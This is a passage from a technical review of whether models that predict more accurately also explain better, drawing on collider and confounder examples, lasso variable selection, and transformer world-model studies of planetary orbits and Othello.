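The result is less damaging to explanation than it seems, because a model with the true form can still have the wrong numbers. With 25 observations, the estimated effect of fertiliser has a standard error of √(4/25) = 0.4, which is larger than the effect itself. If the noise is normal, the estimate will be negative about 23% of the time, and the researcher with the true model will conclude that fertiliser harms crops. Leaving fertiliser out is equivalent to estimating its effect as 0, which is wrong by only 0.3. The two models predict equally well when the standard error equals the effect. Below 44 observations, the smaller model predicts better because the sample contains too little information to estimate fertiliser's effect well. Wu and colleagues likewise found that simplified models sometimes give better parameter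 estimates as well as better predictions.

Leaving out a variable can improve an estimate of a causal effect even when the variable is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that each unit of a confounder raises the treatment by 1 and the outcome by 0.2, and that the confounder and both noise terms have variance 1. A researcher who ignores the confounder will overestimate the treatment's effect by 0.1 on average. Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025) derive a criterion for when to leave out a confounder in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*. By that criterion, the biased estimate has a lower expected squared error than the unbiased one in samples of fewer than 54 observations. In larger samples, the bias outweighs the reduction in variance, so the researcher should include the confounder.

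Colbaugh and colleagues give an example with real data. For each of 6,000 emails, half of them spam, they counted how often each of about 10,000 words occurred, then compressed these counts into a smaller number of combined features. Using more features reproduced the counts more faithfully, but their spam filter's accuracy peaked at about 25 features and then declined. This illustrates variance well but is a weaker example of explanation losing to prediction, because even a perfect summary of word counts would not explain why an email is spam.

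### An error that more data cannot cure

Suppose that a college gives each applicant a score z by adding up sporting ability x, academic ability y and luck in the interview u:

z = x + y + u

The three components are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher with the college's records wants to know whether sport affects academic ability. In this example, it has no effect.

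A regression of y on x gets this right. The coefficient of x is 0, and the expected squared error is 1, since sporting ability doesn't help to predict academic ability. Now the researcher adds z. For an applicant with known x and z, academic ability and luck must add up to z − x. Since they vary equally, the best guess is that each contributes half:

ŷ = (z − x)/2 = 0.5z − 0.5x

The error is now (y − u)/2, which has a variance of 0.5. The researcher has halved the error variance but moved the estimated effect of sport from the correct 0 to −0.5.

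The negative coefficient appears because, among applicants with the same total, those with more sporting ability must have less of everything else. A student who read the coefficient as a causal effect might give up football to get better grades, but doing so wouldn't help. Statisticians call a variable like z a collider because two or more causes affect it.

More applicants would make this worse, because the estimate would settle more precisely on −0.5. Held-out data from the same college would not reveal the problem either, as with the chest drains. In the decomposition, bias means bias in the predictions, and the model with z has none, because its equation is the right one for predicting y from x and z. It predicts better because it reduces the noise from 1 to 0.5, and that advantage doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

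Only some interventions would expose the mistake. Suppose a coach raises every applicant's sporting ability by one unit. Their scores also rise by one unit, so the two changes cancel in the equation and the prediction of academic ability correctly stays the same. But if the college adds a point to everyone's score, the equation wrongly predicts a rise of 0.5 in academic ability. Someone who knows how the college calculates the score can therefore use the equation safely, and can even work out from it that sport has no effect on academic ability. Someone who knows only that the equation predicts well is likely to misread it.

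This is the causal mechanism behind Goodhart's law, in which something raises the proxy without advancing the goal. It doesn't need the heavy selection that critics usually have in mind. A researcher with a large sample who compares only these two models and keeps the more accurate one will get the effect of sport wrong essentially every time. In the regressional mechanism, by contrast, the highest scorer was still the best choice.

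Ignoring anything that happens after the outcome would avoid the collider in the college example, but it might not in a medical example from *When Everyone Can Build a Model*. In that paper, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) simulated a drug that lowers blood pressure. Including one of the other variables in a regression with the dose removes the confounding between dose and pressure and recovers the true effect. Another variable is a collider because it shares one hidden cause with the dose and a different hidden cause with the pressure. Neither the dose nor the pressure causes it, so it could come before both.

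The regression that included this collider fitted best of those Van Aalst and colleagues compared, but its estimated effect had the wrong sign. When they used the estimates in a standard mechanical model of arterial pressure, the version with the collider predicted that pressure would rise after an increase in dose, instead of falling. A doctor who chose between the versions by their fit would have picked the one that got the direction wrong.

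### Simulations in which accuracy tracks explanation

Neither example shows how often accuracy and explanation agree in practice. Scholz and Bürkner (2022) ran the largest test of this for ordinary statistical models in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*. They generated 28,800 datasets of 100 observations each, with known causes and effects, and fitted 60 models to each dataset.

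The task was always to estimate the effect of x on y. Four other variables were available:

- a common cause of x and y
- another cause of y
- another cause of x
- a common effect of x and y, which is a collider

The ideal model for this task includes the common cause and the other cause of y. Scholz and Bürkner compared it with four versions that each contained one mistake. Leaving out the common cause or adding the collider biases the estimated effect, however much data there is. Leaving out the other cause of y or adding the other cause of x makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

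Within each version they varied the statistical assumptions, such as the shape of the outcome's distribution and the curve that connects it to the inputs. They measured predictive accuracy on left-out observations with a log score, which is log loss with the sign reversed. They measured explanation by how well a model recovered the true effect of x, using the bias and root mean squared error of its estimates and how often it detected a real effect or reported one that didn't exist.

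For the causally unbiased versions, better predictions went with better explanations. In the plots, the error in the estimated effect was about half as large for the best predictors as for the worst. The next table gives the percentage of datasets in which models that predicted better also had a smaller error in the effect. Each range covers several simulation settings.

| Outcome | Causally unbiased models | Causally biased models |
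|---|---|---|
| Positive, with no upper limit | 95–99% | 59–79% |
| Between a lower and an upper limit | 63–94% | 51–93% |

The biased models did worse in most settings, but about as well as the unbiased ones in some settings with a two-sided limit. The clearest difference was in how often they produced false alarms, meaning they showed an effect of x when there was none. The unbiased models did this about 5% of the time, the intended rate, or came closer to that rate as their predictions improved. Biased models that predicted better produced false alarms more often, except where nearly all of the biased models already produced them. Improving a biased model's statistical assumptions can therefore lead to more confidence in a false conclusion.

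The study's result is narrower than its title may suggest. Scholz and Bürkner compared models only with others that had the same inputs, and therefore the same causal structure. They did not compare the version with the collider to the ideal one, since they already knew that a collider can improve predictions and spoil the estimate. Their result supports using accuracy to choose between, say, two shapes for the distribution of incomes, but not to decide whether to include the college's score.

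They regard it as an open question whether accuracy is a good guide among models that have different inputs but are all causally unbiased. In simple linear cases, the more accurate model is usually also the better one for estimating an effect, but nobody has tested this systematically. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of rain on the harvest. Adding fertiliser to the model starts to improve predictions at 44 observations. It starts to make the estimate more precise at about 48, according to the variance formula that Rutsch and colleagues use for models with an intercept. Adding an input that affects only rainfall would make both the predictions and the estimate worse.

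The simulations have other limits. Scholz and Bürkner excluded about 7% of the models, mostly because the fitting procedure failed or the predictions were extremely poor. They also used simple additive models with all relevant variables available. In practice, researchers often haven't measured the common cause, so they can't build the unbiased version.

### Which variables an accurate model uses

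Researchers with hundreds of possible inputs usually can't work out the causal role of each one, so it is tempting to choose inputs by predictive accuracy. A popular method is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of its coefficients. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, so the remaining inputs look like the ones that matter. Researchers generally set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the sample into parts, fit the model on all but one, score it on the one they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

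Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, used ordinary regression and the lasso to predict the logarithm of a home's value from 150 variables in the 2011 American Housing Survey. On the 10,000 homes used for fitting, ordinary regression explained 47.3% of the variance and the lasso 46.0%. On 41,808 other homes, ordinary regression explained 41.7% and the lasso 43.3%. The lasso shrinks its coefficients towards zero, which biases them, but here the reduction in the variance of its predictions outweighed the bias.

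They then divided all 51,808 homes at random into ten parts and fitted a lasso with the same penalty to each. The lasso dropped more than half of the variables every time, but different ones in different parts, with few stable patterns. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same. Ten researchers who each had one part might have published ten different accounts of what determines house prices, which is the problem Breiman had described.

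The lists are unstable because many of the variables can stand in for each other. Homes with more rooms tend to have more floor area, so a model can predict the price from either. Chance differences between samples then determine which one the lasso keeps. The choice hardly affects the predictions, but it matters a great deal to an owner who wants to know whether dividing a large room in two will raise the price.

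Refitting on different parts of the data is therefore a useful check. Van Aalst and colleagues point out that disagreement among well-fitting models is strong evidence that the data do not settle a question, while agreement is only weak evidence that they do. The same applies to refits, since ten lassos might all keep the same collider.

Luo, Fithian and Lei (2024), in *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection*, simulated 600 observations with 200 inputs, only 20 of which had any effect, so the irrelevant inputs a model chose could be counted. The false discovery rate is the average share of a model's chosen inputs that are irrelevant. When the inputs were independent, the lasso with the best cross-validated accuracy had a high rate. A common rule of thumb, which picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the best, lowered the rate to a reasonable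 level with little loss of accuracy. But when each input had a correlation of 0.8 with its neighbours, every model with competitive accuracy had a false discovery rate above 40%.

Such mistakes can occur even when effects are strong, although they are usually attributed to correlation and weak effects. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) describes simulations in which the lasso added inputs as its penalty fell from a high starting value. On average, it had selected only 16% of the inputs with real effects when it added the first irrelevant one. By the time it had selected all the inputs with real effects, it had always added at least 22 irrelevant ones, and sometimes 54.

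More data improves the predictions of such models but does not necessarily correct their lists of inputs. *Risk-consistency of cross-validation with lasso-type procedures* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the error of a cross-validated lasso approaches that of the best possible linear predictor. But the paper does not guarantee that the lasso will choose the right inputs, because Jun Shao showed in 1993 that cross-validation does not in general find the true model, even with unlimited data. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) cites another result in which tuning for accuracy did not consistently recover the right inputs, even though the inputs were uncorrelated.

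The decomposition of prediction error helps explain why. A useless input adds only σ²/n to the expected error, so with a million observations, including it makes almost no difference. Hagerty and Srinivasan derived a practical rule from their inequality: keep the larger model if the usual F statistic for comparing the two exceeds 2 − m/n. The rule is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't test whether an input belongs in the true model. In a large sample the threshold is about 2, and the F statistic for a single useless input exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, even as the sample grows. A researcher who tested 100 useless inputs one at a time would keep about 16 of them.

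These mistakes are less serious than including a collider. In a large sample the estimated effect of a useless input will be very close to zero, so a researcher who looks at the sizes of the coefficients, and not just at which inputs were selected, will not be badly misled. Cross-validation comes with no guarantee, but the 2013 paper's simulations suggest that it often chooses inputs fairly well. The danger is greater when inputs are strongly correlated, because an irrelevant input can then be assigned much of the coefficient that belongs to a real cause.

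### When accuracy is a safe guide

Predictive accuracy is a fairly safe guide to explanation when researchers have enough data to estimate the effects and good reason to think their candidate models contain the right variables. They can then use accuracy to choose the shape of a relationship or the distribution of the noise. It is also fairly safe to reject a model for predicting badly once researchers have ruled out poor measurements and small samples as the cause.

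Accuracy is an unsafe basis for deciding which variables are causes. The reasons to include or exclude a variable have to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the college calculates its scores. This knowledge can be wrong too, and van Aalst and colleagues warn that a mistaken assumption can exclude the true causal structure without anything in the data showing it. They recommend identifying the causal structures that remain possible, then designing an experiment whose results would differ depending on which one is true.

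Shmueli suggests a more modest use of accurate models as benchmarks. If a flexible model predicts much better than the best available theory, the theory may be missing something, and researchers should look for it. This is good advice as long as they check what the flexible model uses. At the college, a model that used the total score would set a benchmark error of 0.5. A researcher who couldn't get the error of a correct model below 1 might then waste years looking for a connection between sport and academic ability.

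## Whether networks trained to predict find the laws behind their data

A lasso can only choose among variables that someone has measured. A neural network forms its own internal quantities during training, so in principle it could find a cause that nobody gave it. Planetary orbits are a good test because we know the law behind them. Kepler could predict where a planet would be. Newton's law of gravitation explained the planet's path by a force towards the Sun, and the same law explained tides and falling apples. A network could predict orbits as well as Kepler did without having found Newton's force.

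### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The orbits resembled those of known planets around other stars. For each system, they recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals of either a week or six months, as one sequence of 1,000 observations.

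They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind most language models. It learned by predicting the next token, so the researchers had to turn positions into tokens. They divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The network predicted extremely well. Its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999 in systems it had not seen. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead than that of a rule predicting that each planet stays where it is, and still roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

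In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its state: the masses of the planet and the star, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Accurate predictions do not show that the network relies on this state, so Vafa and colleagues needed another test.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to infer when several fit its data. Suppose we tell people that whales and bats belong to group A and that sharks and sparrows belong to group B, then ask which group dogs belong to. Someone who thinks in terms of mammals will say A. Someone who sorts animals by where they live can't tell, since each group contains one animal that swims and one that flies. We can learn which categories people use from how they extend a few examples.

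Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to networks in a test they called an inductive bias probe. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and in each dataset the output was a different simple function of the Newtonian state. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning they continued its training on the new task. A copy that relies on the state should give similar answers for two moments with similar states, however different the sequences before them.

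For two new moments x and x′, they measured how alike the copies' answers were:

Î(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E_D is the average over all 100 datasets. A value near zero means the copies treat the two moments alike. The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. A network with a Newtonian inductive bias would match the oracle. This network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

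### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict force. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbit of each planet in our solar system. It predicted the force at the other points poorly, although an oracle given the true state did well with the same examples.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems. To find out what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy. In the formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

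| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same program found the true law all five times when it was given the oracle's predictions.

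Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions had followed any simple law, even a wrong one, the five formulas should have been similar. More likely, the predictions followed no simple law, and the program fitted a different formula to each sample. The network still failed to find Newton's law, but the differing formulas are weak evidence that it contained five laws.

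A more serious objection is that nobody could have worked out these forces from the orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. The length of its year, T, depends on the size of the orbit, a, and on the sum of the masses:

T² = 4π²a³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))

The planets' masses ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Around a star like the Sun, replacing the lightest planet with the heaviest shortens the year by only 0.05% but makes the force 10,000 times stronger. The oracle received the masses as inputs, which gave it a large advantage.

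Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. They gave the network two true force values from each test system, enough in principle to work out m₁m₂, since Fr² stays constant along an orbit. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Such bodies circle a common centre, and the heavier one stays closer to it, so the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the equation for T gives the sum. The second network's input therefore contained the necessary information, but symbolic regression still produced a false law, F ∝ m₁e^(−r).

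The objection also doesn't apply to the test on our own solar system. The researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the direction of the force never depended on the masses. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated this kind of test with a network of about the same size but only 100,000 orbits. They gave it 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain next-token network averaged 0.337 over 16 tests. Their best version, which predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and had extra training on how its internal representation of a planet changes over time, averaged 0.544. That result came from a single training run, and the predicted forces were still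 far from pointing reliably at the star.

### Different states with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on two simpler worlds where they could see what the networks had missed. In the first, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The only illegal moves are steps off either end. Five types of network learned to predict the next move, and their top prediction was always legal.

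When the number of states is finite, the probe gives two scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first measures whether fine-tuned copies give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same state. The second measures whether they give different answers when the states differ. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of what it has read, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

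The difference between the two designs makes sense because a transformer can look back at every earlier token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) points out that transformers therefore have no built-in incentive to compress the past into a state that they update as they go. A transformer can work out from scratch at every step whether the walker is at an end.

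Vafa and colleagues found that the networks confused positions with the same legal moves more often than positions with different legal moves. At the second, third and fourth positions, for example, all three moves are legal, so a network can predict a legal next move without telling these positions apart.

The same happened in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The networks' top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned some of the networks to output the whole board, those networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

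A network that merges such boards should eventually lose accuracy, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that always gets the set of legal next tokens right has recovered the whole world. This is a precise version of the view that predicting well requires understanding the domain, at least if knowing the rules counts as understanding.

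The proof fails if "exactly" becomes "almost exactly". Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and play until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues found that something similar can happen with real streets when they trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But the map reconstructed from their predictions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, and the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours. In a follow-up study of street maps, Teoh and colleagues found that every network scored perfectly on a test of whether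 its next moves were legal, but the networks' maps differed in quality.

However, one of the Othello networks in the 2024 study passed the stricter tests. It was trained on synthetic games, while a network trained on championship games failed. Strong players avoid most of the strange positions that the rules allow, so their games cover less of what the rules permit. The failures therefore depend on the variety of the data as well as on the goal of predicting the next token.

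### The board inside an Othello network

The best evidence that prediction can produce a world model also comes from Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained probes, which are small models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Unlike the inductive bias probe, these probes don't change the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes misread 26.2% of squares in an untrained network but only 1.7% in the trained one.

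These probes were small networks themselves, so they might have computed the board instead of finding it in the larger network's activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues settled most of this doubt later in 2023. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), they found that a linear probe, which can only add up activity with fixed weights, also recovers the board if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), such probes read the board with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the activity those probes relied on and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

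Researchers have also shown that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. They flipped a disc on that board by changing the activity that encodes it, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of state tracking as a sign of understanding, and *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that networks trained on chess contain similar representations.

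A network can represent the board and still do badly on the inductive bias probe, which may be partly because of how the probe works. Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ in only a square or two. This is usually sensible, but the probe counts it as a failure to tell states apart.

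Their results on less arbitrary tasks are more favourable. When they fine-tuned the transformer to classify whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without the earlier training on moves. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught it something about the board that helped with a new task.

Vafa and colleagues cite other researchers who looked inside an Othello network and found "bags of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb, instead of one coherent procedure. Together these rules can produce a correct board, but some of them may work only in the kinds of game that the network has seen.

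### What the tokens did to the map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to specific design choices. The first was the 7,000 bins, each treated as a separate token. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their lists start out no more alike than those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours.

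Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. The best linear estimate of a bin's true coordinate from the network's representation had an R² of about 0.86. In this representation, the points of a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately from such a poor map.

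Liu and colleagues then measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. They used small networks that predicted a simple wave along one axis and found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

If we double the number of bins, we therefore need about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it doesn't need to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to small errors that build up when a network forecasts many steps ahead from its own predictions. With ordinary numbers, the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit the errors because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random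 noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

Vafa and colleagues chose between two designs by accuracy and picked the one that damaged the map. This looks like a small case of Goodhart's law. It was avoidable, because once Liu and colleagues fixed the instability, the design with the better map also predicted better.

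### Two positions or a hundred

The second design choice was the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can use. This choice provides the most direct test so far of whether selecting for accuracy can select against the true law.

Newton's laws need surprisingly little history. If Δt is the short time between observations and **r** is a planet's position relative to its star, then approximately

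**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's last movement in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends the path towards the star. The acceleration **a**, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, equals −GM**r**/|**r**|³, where M is the star's mass. If M is known, a network that can work out the force needs only two positions to predict the third.

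With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the points and continue along it. An astronomer who knew Kepler's laws but nothing about gravity could do the same.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on simulated orbits of a single planet. They then used linear probes to look for the force, both its strength and its two components, and for the geometry of the ellipse, including its length, its width and the direction it points.

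| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error of long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Between these two extremes, as the context got longer, the network gradually represented the ellipse better and the force worse.

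A developer who trained networks with several context lengths and kept the best forecaster, as is normal practice, would choose the one with 100 positions. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, M is the accuracy of the forecasts and G is how precisely the network represents the force. Within this set of networks, G falls as M rises, so stricter selection for accuracy lowers G. The highest scorer is therefore the worst choice by G, whereas under simple noise it was still the best.

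This is because a long history improves forecasts even if the network doesn't use the force. A network given two positions has to estimate the planet's speed from a single movement. In these simulations the positions are 0.2 time units apart, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. If each position is wrong by about 0.01, the estimated speed will be wrong by about 0.07, or 7%. A network given 100 positions can average out such errors by fitting an ellipse to them. Of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, this is closest to the causal one, as with the chest drains, although the ellipse correctly describes the orbit, whereas a drain is not the disease itself.

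Several facts limit what we can conclude from the experiment. Liu and colleagues set the context length themselves, so selecting for accuracy did not cause the loss of the force. The Keplerian network also still contained information about the force, since the probe accounted for about 90% of the force's variation. And the conflict appeared in only one of their design choices. Replacing bins with ordinary numbers and adding noise had improved the forecasts and also given the network an accurate map.

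Christou and colleagues found similarly mixed results using a different measure of physical correctness. A planet's angular momentum, the amount of its rotational motion around the star, stays constant along its orbit, so any drift in a forecast is a physical error. Their plain network was the worst of six versions both at forecasting positions and at keeping angular momentum steady. But the version with the most accurate positions was only fourth best at avoiding drift. In this small comparison, choosing among the other five by accuracy would have been a poor way to find the one with the least drift.

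Liu and colleagues' recipe shows that a transformer can represent the force, but it is not a general method for discovering laws. They tried a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions, and someone with data from an unknown domain would not know what to try. Their simulated stars also all had the same mass. If the mass varies, as it did in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving but not how strongly the star pulls it, so the network would need at least a third.

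### Whether a probe shows use or only presence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network had learned the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge. They repeated Vafa and colleagues' experiment but left the trained network unchanged and read the force with a linear probe. On 50 sets of test systems unlike the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

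They also found a plausible cause in the fine-tuning data, where every star had the same mass and the forces covered a narrow range. The network could therefore reduce its error on that data without keeping everything it had learned. The parts of the network that changed most lost some of their information about speed and distance. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true values, so they generally fell when the true values rose.

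This is a good reason not to treat failure after fine-tuning as proof that a network never contained a quantity. But the recovered physics is approximate. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variation in the force, similar to what Liu and colleagues found in their Keplerian network. The probe did badly on Venus and Uranus. Internò and colleagues extracted, as their best formula, 0.1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r².

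There is also a simpler explanation for why a linear probe can find the force. We can rearrange the equation for the next position:

**a**(t) ≈ [**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt)] / Δt²

The right side only adds and subtracts three successive positions. If a linear probe can read the last two positions and the forecast of the next one from a network, a linear probe can also read the acceleration. This would be true even if the network made its forecast by continuing an ellipse, in which case the force would be present in the network but play no part in the prediction.

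The objection has less weight for the network with a context of two positions. The rest of its calculation gives a straight line, so it could hardly predict the bend in the path without computing something equivalent to the force. For the networks with long contexts, someone would need to run an experiment like the one on Othello, changing the activity that encodes the force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. None of these orbit studies reports such an experiment.

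Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a probe added afterwards by an investigator can show that a system carries certain information, but that this information counts as the system's own competence only if the system itself can use it. By this standard, Othello-GPT understands something about the board, since it uses the board to choose moves. The frozen orbit network has not yet met the standard for force.

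Internò and colleagues also tested networks that predict the flow of gas in and around stars. In one simulation, their probes could most easily read the gas's internal energy from the two networks with the lowest prediction errors. In another, where every network predicted badly, the probes found almost nothing. This supports the view that networks that predict better also represent more of the physics. But the energy in the first simulation was 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole region, and pressure was one of the inputs, so a network could provide that information by passing the pressure along.

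### Whether Kepler's ellipse counts as understanding

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and understanding conflict only if the goal is to learn the force. If the goal is to learn the ellipse, the network with the longest context both forecasts best and captures the geometry best, so accuracy is an excellent proxy for understanding.

This choice would be reasonable. Kepler's ellipses are among the great discoveries of science, and a few numbers describing an ellipse can replace a hundred separate positions. Freeborn holds that a system has more understanding when its internal model captures stable regularities more compactly and its predictions hold in a wider range of conditions. By this standard, a network that represents the shape of an orbit almost perfectly has much more understanding than one that has memorised its data.

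Woodward's standard separates the two networks more sharply. Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was in a circular orbit around it. The planet would then be moving just fast enough to escape. Anyone who knows the force law can work this out, but someone who knows only that orbits are ellipses would expect the planet to stay on the same circle. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* makes a similar point about Newton, whose contribution was "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

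Liu and colleagues speculate that their Newtonian network will do better in unfamiliar conditions. It could easily fail, because it was trained on only one star with one mass and might keep applying the old force after such a change. The Keplerian network might even adapt sooner, since it uses a longer history from which it could detect that the path had changed. The two networks represent different quantities, but until someone runs this test, we won't know whether only one of them can predict the effects of interventions.

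### From small networks to general models

All of these orbit networks learned from positions alone. A large language model has also been trained on physics textbooks, so it only has to recognise when Newton's law applies rather than discover the law itself.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around its star and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without saying what those ten numbers measured, and asked for the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the true law from any of them.

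All three models could have written down Newton's law if asked. They failed to connect it to an unlabelled column of numbers, which many physics students might also fail to do. Newer models may well have overcome this problem, which is different from the one in the orbit networks.

The small networks are more useful for studying what prediction alone can teach, because researchers control everything that goes into them. But the results still depend heavily on design. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on orbital data and did recover the law of gravitation. Lemos's team had already built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it only had to learn the missing force.

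## Whether further gains in prediction widen the gap

Among the single-planet orbit networks, those that forecast better represented the force less precisely. To find out how common this is, we need studies that measured how well some goal was met as predictive accuracy improved.

Further gains in predictive accuracy may bring more of the goal, leave it unchanged, or reduce it. In the last case, the most accurate predictors achieve less of the goal than some less accurate ones, as can happen with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed errors.

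The gap between predictive scores and understanding can widen even when understanding isn't falling. If scores reflect both understanding and luck, higher scores overstate understanding by more, but the top scorer is still the best choice. We could conclude that pushing for more accuracy had stopped working only if understanding levelled off or fell as scores rose.

Nobody can measure understanding directly, so these studies measured something else, such as how closely a model resembles human readers or how many problems it solves. A decline in such a measure as prediction improves is evidence about understanding only to the extent that the measure reflects understanding.

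### Models that predict words too well to read like people

People take longer to read words they did not expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the words before it. This is also the word's ideal code length. Since language models output these probabilities, researchers can test whether the words a model assigns low probability are also the ones people find surprising.

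For some years, language models that predicted text better also fit human reading times better. Goodkind and Bicknell found this in 2018 with models that were small by later standards. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, then tested larger ones, including five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, which ranged from about 125 million to 66 billion weights.

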